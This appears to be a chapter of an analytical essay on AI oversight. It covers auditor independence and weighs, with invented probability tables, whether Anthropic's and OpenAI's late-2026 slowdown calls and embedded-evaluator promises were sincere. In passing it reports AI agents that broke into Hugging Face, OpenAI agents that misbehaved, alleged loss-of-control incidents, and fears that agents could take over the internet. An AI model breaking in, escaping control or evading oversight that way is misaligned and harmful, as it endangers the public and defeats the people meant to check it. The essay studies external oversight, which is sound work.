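An auditor has less reason to be frank if the company it examines chooses it, pays it and can replace it. In an invented example, an auditor makes $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for ten years, so the contract is worth $10 million. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 50%, it costs the auditor $4 million on average. A soft report might carry a 10% chance of a scandal that would cost the auditor $20 million in other business, or $2 million on average, which would leave it $2 million better off than the harsh report.

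If the developer needed a regulator's consent to dismiss the auditor, a harsh report might raise the chance of dismissal only from 10% to 15%. The report would then cost the auditor $500,000 on average, and the auditor would earn more by being honest, even though the developer still paid the fee.

Refusing payment does not make an assessor fully independent either, because companies can still deny it future access. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It disclosed, as few assessors do, that it values strong working relationships with companies and worried that a critical report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. It said these concerns affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but that it stood by its substantive conclusions.

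American law on company accounts deals with part of this problem. Since 2002, a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, has had to hire and oversee a listed company's auditor. The auditor cannot sell the company most kinds of consulting, and a public board inspects its work. The auditor named in September's White House accord would be more independent if each developer's board committee hired it on similar terms, provided the chief executive did not control the committee.

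Several proposals would make outside checks compulsory. In June 2026 Dario Amodei proposed mandatory third-party testing. That month two members of Congress released a draft bill that would require audits of the largest developers twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The draft would also override state laws on developing AI models for three years. Compulsory audits would guarantee work for auditors, but a developer that can choose its auditor may still pick the most lenient one. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a fee charged to all developers.

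A listed company that replaces its financial auditor must announce the change within four business days. It must also ask the old auditor to state in a letter whether it agrees with the company's explanation, and then publish the letter. Even without a new law, AI developers could promise to do the same whenever they end an assessor's contract or access.

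## Testing the September 2026 calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down. He also promised that outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic with nearly the same access as its own staff, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day. By early December outsiders could see much of what each company had done about these promises, so we can apply all the tests of sincerity to the same set of promises.

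### What Amodei, Altman and the others said

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And the break-in at Hugging Face had persuaded him that a more capable group of agents, behaving equally badly, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

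1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading developer gives an outside team "ongoing, employee-like access". The team checks whether the company follows its own safety practices, reports incidents, and helps assess models while they are still in training.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
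3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself alone only to the evaluators. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

His title echoed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of AI companies had published in July and their companies had endorsed. The endorsement committed the companies to nothing, but it shows that the idea was circulating weeks before Amodei's essay.

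Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development, and said this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he also said OpenAI would adopt independent evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Only Altman matched Anthropic's promise, and neither he nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

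### The suspicious reading

Amodei named no model that Anthropic would delay. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models earlier that month, and Anthropic released another model ten days after the essay. Anthropic had also confidentially sent American regulators a draft prospectus for a share offering. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* raised this as a commercial tension, and some readers took Amodei's essay for marketing ahead of the offering.

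Others suspected a political purpose, including Vice President JD Vance, who compared the companies' requests for regulation to a Trojan horse. Alberto, who believed Amodei's worries were sincere, thought Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that other companies would struggle to catch up. If he is right, limiting everyone's progress could preserve the two companies' lead.

Amodei never promised to hold back a product, so none of this shows that he broke a promise. It does show that he left out the kind of promise that would cost his company the most money. A company interested only in its reputation would have left it out, but so would a sincere company that expected its competitors to carry on if it held back.

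### The companies' replies

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had long called for regulation, even when this brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. He said he hadn't asked for a slowdown earlier because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little from extra time with them. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong. The explanation is plausible, but it also means that Amodei came to favour slowing down only once Anthropic was among the leaders.

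In October he cited a larger sacrifice. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, quotes him as saying that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders can see roughly how long Anthropic waited but must take its word for the size of the lead.

The better argument for sincerity is that asking for a slowdown was politically risky. President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, also disagreed with Amodei. The federal government buys AI, controls exports and had already asked OpenAI to limit a release. A company that wanted only to look responsible could have praised safety in general terms without asking for something the president opposed.

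The calls did the two companies little political harm, since Trump signed the White House accord with both on 29 September. Amodei and Altman could not have counted on that when they spoke, but they could expect some public approval to offset the president's displeasure, because Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic four days before the essay had made fear of AI a mainstream subject.

### Whether outsiders can check the promise

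The promise of evaluators with "employee-like access" is clear on some of the five questions for judging a promise. It is clear who must act and what they must do, though neither man defined the phrase. Outsiders can still judge the access by the ordinary meaning of those words, since an employee can usually talk to any colleague, read internal messages and stay for longer than a few weeks. Anthropic was to start "now", while Altman set no date. The evaluators can report whether they got the access if the company lets them publish. Neither company faces a penalty for failing.

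The call to slow down is much harder to check, because Amodei gave no speed and no target. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the outside group METR, has since measured how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

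This doesn't show that Anthropic is hypocritical, because nearly all of the period came before the essay, and the acceleration was Amodei's first reason for writing it. But later observers can use the figure as a baseline.

### What slowing down has cost

Anthropic's main sacrifice since September has been to delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. By a rough calculation, this alone would slow the company only a little. If its progress stopped completely for six weeks of a year and ran at 1.9 times the old rate for the other 46, the average would be 1.9 × 46/52, or about 1.7 times the old rate. Progress did not stop, because Anthropic continued small-scale research and had other models to work on.

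Anthropic reassigned staff as well as delaying training. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work in recent months, mostly from teams that train and run models, and was moving more than 100 others. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that Anthropic used the delay to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These are Anthropic's own figures, and a company about to sell shares would want to fix its security even if it weren't worried about AI causing human extinction. But engineers who train models are scarce, so it would be hard for Anthropic to move them only for show.

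Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, so nobody can audit the delay. It also found that Anthropic had listed the delay as a risk to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where the company said it had put off training a new base model "for more than a month". Five weeks later Amodei presented the same decision as leadership on safety.

That discovery helps Anthropic's case more than the post's author acknowledges. The author accepts that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real. The company also disclosed it before the shares went on sale, when bad news could have lowered the price. And if investors already knew about the delay, the rise in the shares on 30 November is poor evidence that the market was rewarding it. Also, an index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes at the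 close that day, which forces some funds to buy them.

The point about products is harder to answer. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before the listing. It recently paused general releases and has delayed the full internal use of one frontier model, but its existing products have stayed on sale.

OpenAI made comparable sacrifices when it paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Unlike Anthropic's training delay, these included holding back a finished product, but OpenAI acted after its own agents had misbehaved.

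### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic kept its promise within 33 days of the essay. On 15 October, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

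Only METR has this access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, for example, carries out narrow reviews and needs permission to publish them. Mowshowitz thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered full employee-like access, because both have trade secrets to protect. But the original promise was for a team, and Anthropic has given one team something close to what was promised.

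METR's November report shows how Anthropic treats an evaluator whose findings are sensitive. METR began that work before the September promise, under different terms. It could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing what drives the acceleration would help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His reason is a good one for a company that fears a race, but it would also suit a company that wants to win one.

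METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

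The public wording was defensible, but it was more reassuring than what Anthropic had written for an evaluator. This is a small, documented instance of the behaviour critics have suspected since Hibbard. The public knows about the difference because Anthropic showed METR the private version and let METR describe how the two differed.

### OpenAI's evaluators

OpenAI took 65 days, and on 16 November it announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic, as a comparison with two of them shows.

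| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Tools comparable to those of internal risk teams | Agreed questions, models and periods | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Approved employees; Apollo can suggest others | Not among the published terms |
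| Publication | No approval needed; narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. In late September 2026, Apollo had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that useful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted less access than that, but kept the right to explain publicly how the limits affected its work.

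METR's part of the pilot is more open because it can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and look for misbehaviour that the company's tests missed. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the main criticisms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, formerly OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's words an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon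 quietly. Korbak had direct knowledge of the matter, but he may also have a grievance, because OpenAI had recently fired him and two other employees who worked on safety.

OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. It may well deepen them, since Transluce says the two organisations intend a broader assessment in early 2027. But OpenAI's announcement linked the pilot to the White House accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that it left out Altman's stronger promise. The company also had other reasons to act. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company that same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

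The pilot improves on what outsiders had before, but it can still count slightly against OpenAI's sincerity. Suppose 100 sincere and 100 insincere developers had made Altman's promise and then signed the accord (these numbers are invented).

| What the developer then does | Sincere | Insincere | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a team nearly full access | 45 | 15 | 3.0 |
| Runs a limited pilot | 45 | 60 | 0.75 |
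| Does nothing | 10 | 25 | 0.4 |

An insincere developer would most often choose a limited pilot, because it satisfies the accord while letting the developer control what outsiders learn. But nearly half of the sincere developers choose it too, perhaps because their lawyers and security staff need time. If OpenAI had promised only a pilot, the same conduct would have counted in its favour.

### Whether lobbying matches

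In November Amodei followed his call with five principles for a law. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, submit to tests and audits, accept embedded evaluators, wait before using a much better model to build the next one, and meet safety standards that rise with capability. Authorities could block training that fell short. These duties go further than his earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which argued that government should have the power to intervene when a company deploys a dangerous system.

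He also wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A developer trying to escape California's rules would not volunteer either point. But he offered five principles rather than a bill, and Congress has little interest in passing a bill that the president opposes. He did back specific bills when answering the objection about China, but they concern chips and would restrict other companies more than his own.

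OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act closely matches Altman's words, because the bill would require every frontier developer to host outside evaluators. OpenAI is therefore asking Congress to require something it has so far only partly delivered. Its September statement on federal rules also left open whether they should override stronger state laws.

### Combining the findings

Combining the evidence requires a definition of "sincere" that a company either meets or does not. Here, a company is sincere if it would accept a substantial loss for safety without being forced to. The ranges below are judgements, and readers who disagree can substitute their own. Each range takes the rows above it into account, so that one decision to look responsible isn't counted several times.

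| Evidence | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Calling for a slowdown that the president opposed | 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Embedded evaluators by December | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Handling of unwelcome information | 0.7 to 0.9 (redactions; milder public wording) | 0.7 to 1.0 (dismissal of safety staff) |
| Delayed training or releases | 1.2 to 1.8 | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| Lobbying since September | 1.0 to 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
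| **All rows multiplied** | **1.3 to 6.3** | **0.5 to 2.9** |

Anthropic's range for evaluators stays below the 3.0 in the invented example because the upcoming share offering gave even an insincere company a reason to keep a well-publicised promise. The range for OpenAI's dismissals reaches 1.0 because outsiders don't know why the company fired the three employees.

Both ends of the combined ranges are unlikely, since every judgement would have to be wrong in the same direction. A reasonable middle value is the square root of the product of the two ends, which is about 2.8 for Anthropic and 1.2 for OpenAI. The next table applies the low, middle and high values to a distrustful observer, who initially puts the chance that a company is sincere at 20%, and to a trusting one, who puts it at 70%.

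| Observer | Anthropic: low, middle, high | OpenAI: low, middle, high |
|---|---|---|
| Distrustful (20%) | 24%, 41%, 61% | 11%, 23%, 42% |
| Trusting (70%) | 75%, 87%, 94% | 54%, 74%, 87% |

The autumn's evidence makes both observers more confident that Anthropic is sincere, mostly because of METR's access. It hardly changes their estimates for OpenAI, because the evaluator pilot and the dismissals roughly cancel the pauses. Judging any one row slightly more harshly or kindly would reverse the direction of that small change. The two observers remain far apart on Anthropic, at 41% and 87%, because they started far apart. All these figures concern whether the companies are sincere, not whether their safety measures are adequate.

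### Observations that would change the result

Several events in 2027 should be more informative than anything since September, because the companies will have to choose between carrying out their plans and doing what they said. The ratios in this table are also judgements, applied to the middle values above.

| Date | Observation | Ratio | Distrustful observer | Trusting observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
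| January 2027 | METR's embedded team confirms that Anthropic finished the promised safety work before training began | 2.0 | 41% to 59% | 87% to 93% |
| January 2027 | Anthropic starts training although METR reports that the work is unfinished | 0.4 | 41% to 22% | 87% to 72% |
| By the end of March 2027 | OpenAI gives at least one team open-ended access and lets it talk to any employee | 2.5 | 23% to 43% | 74% to 87% |
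| By the end of March 2027 | OpenAI lets the broader assessment with Transluce lapse and widens nobody else's access | 0.5 | 23% to 13% | 74% to 58% |

Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI end around mid-January. Its report will list what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused to show it, and the refusals may be more informative than the findings. If OpenAI withheld only material that would help a thief or a rival, the pilot's limits will look like ordinary caution.

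The call to slow down itself will take longer to test. If METR measures Anthropic's progress again in November 2027 on the same index, a figure well below 1.9 times the old rate would suggest that pacing had begun to work, unless Anthropic had run short of ideas or chips. If the figure is above 1.9 times, Anthropic will have sped up in the year after Amodei's essay.
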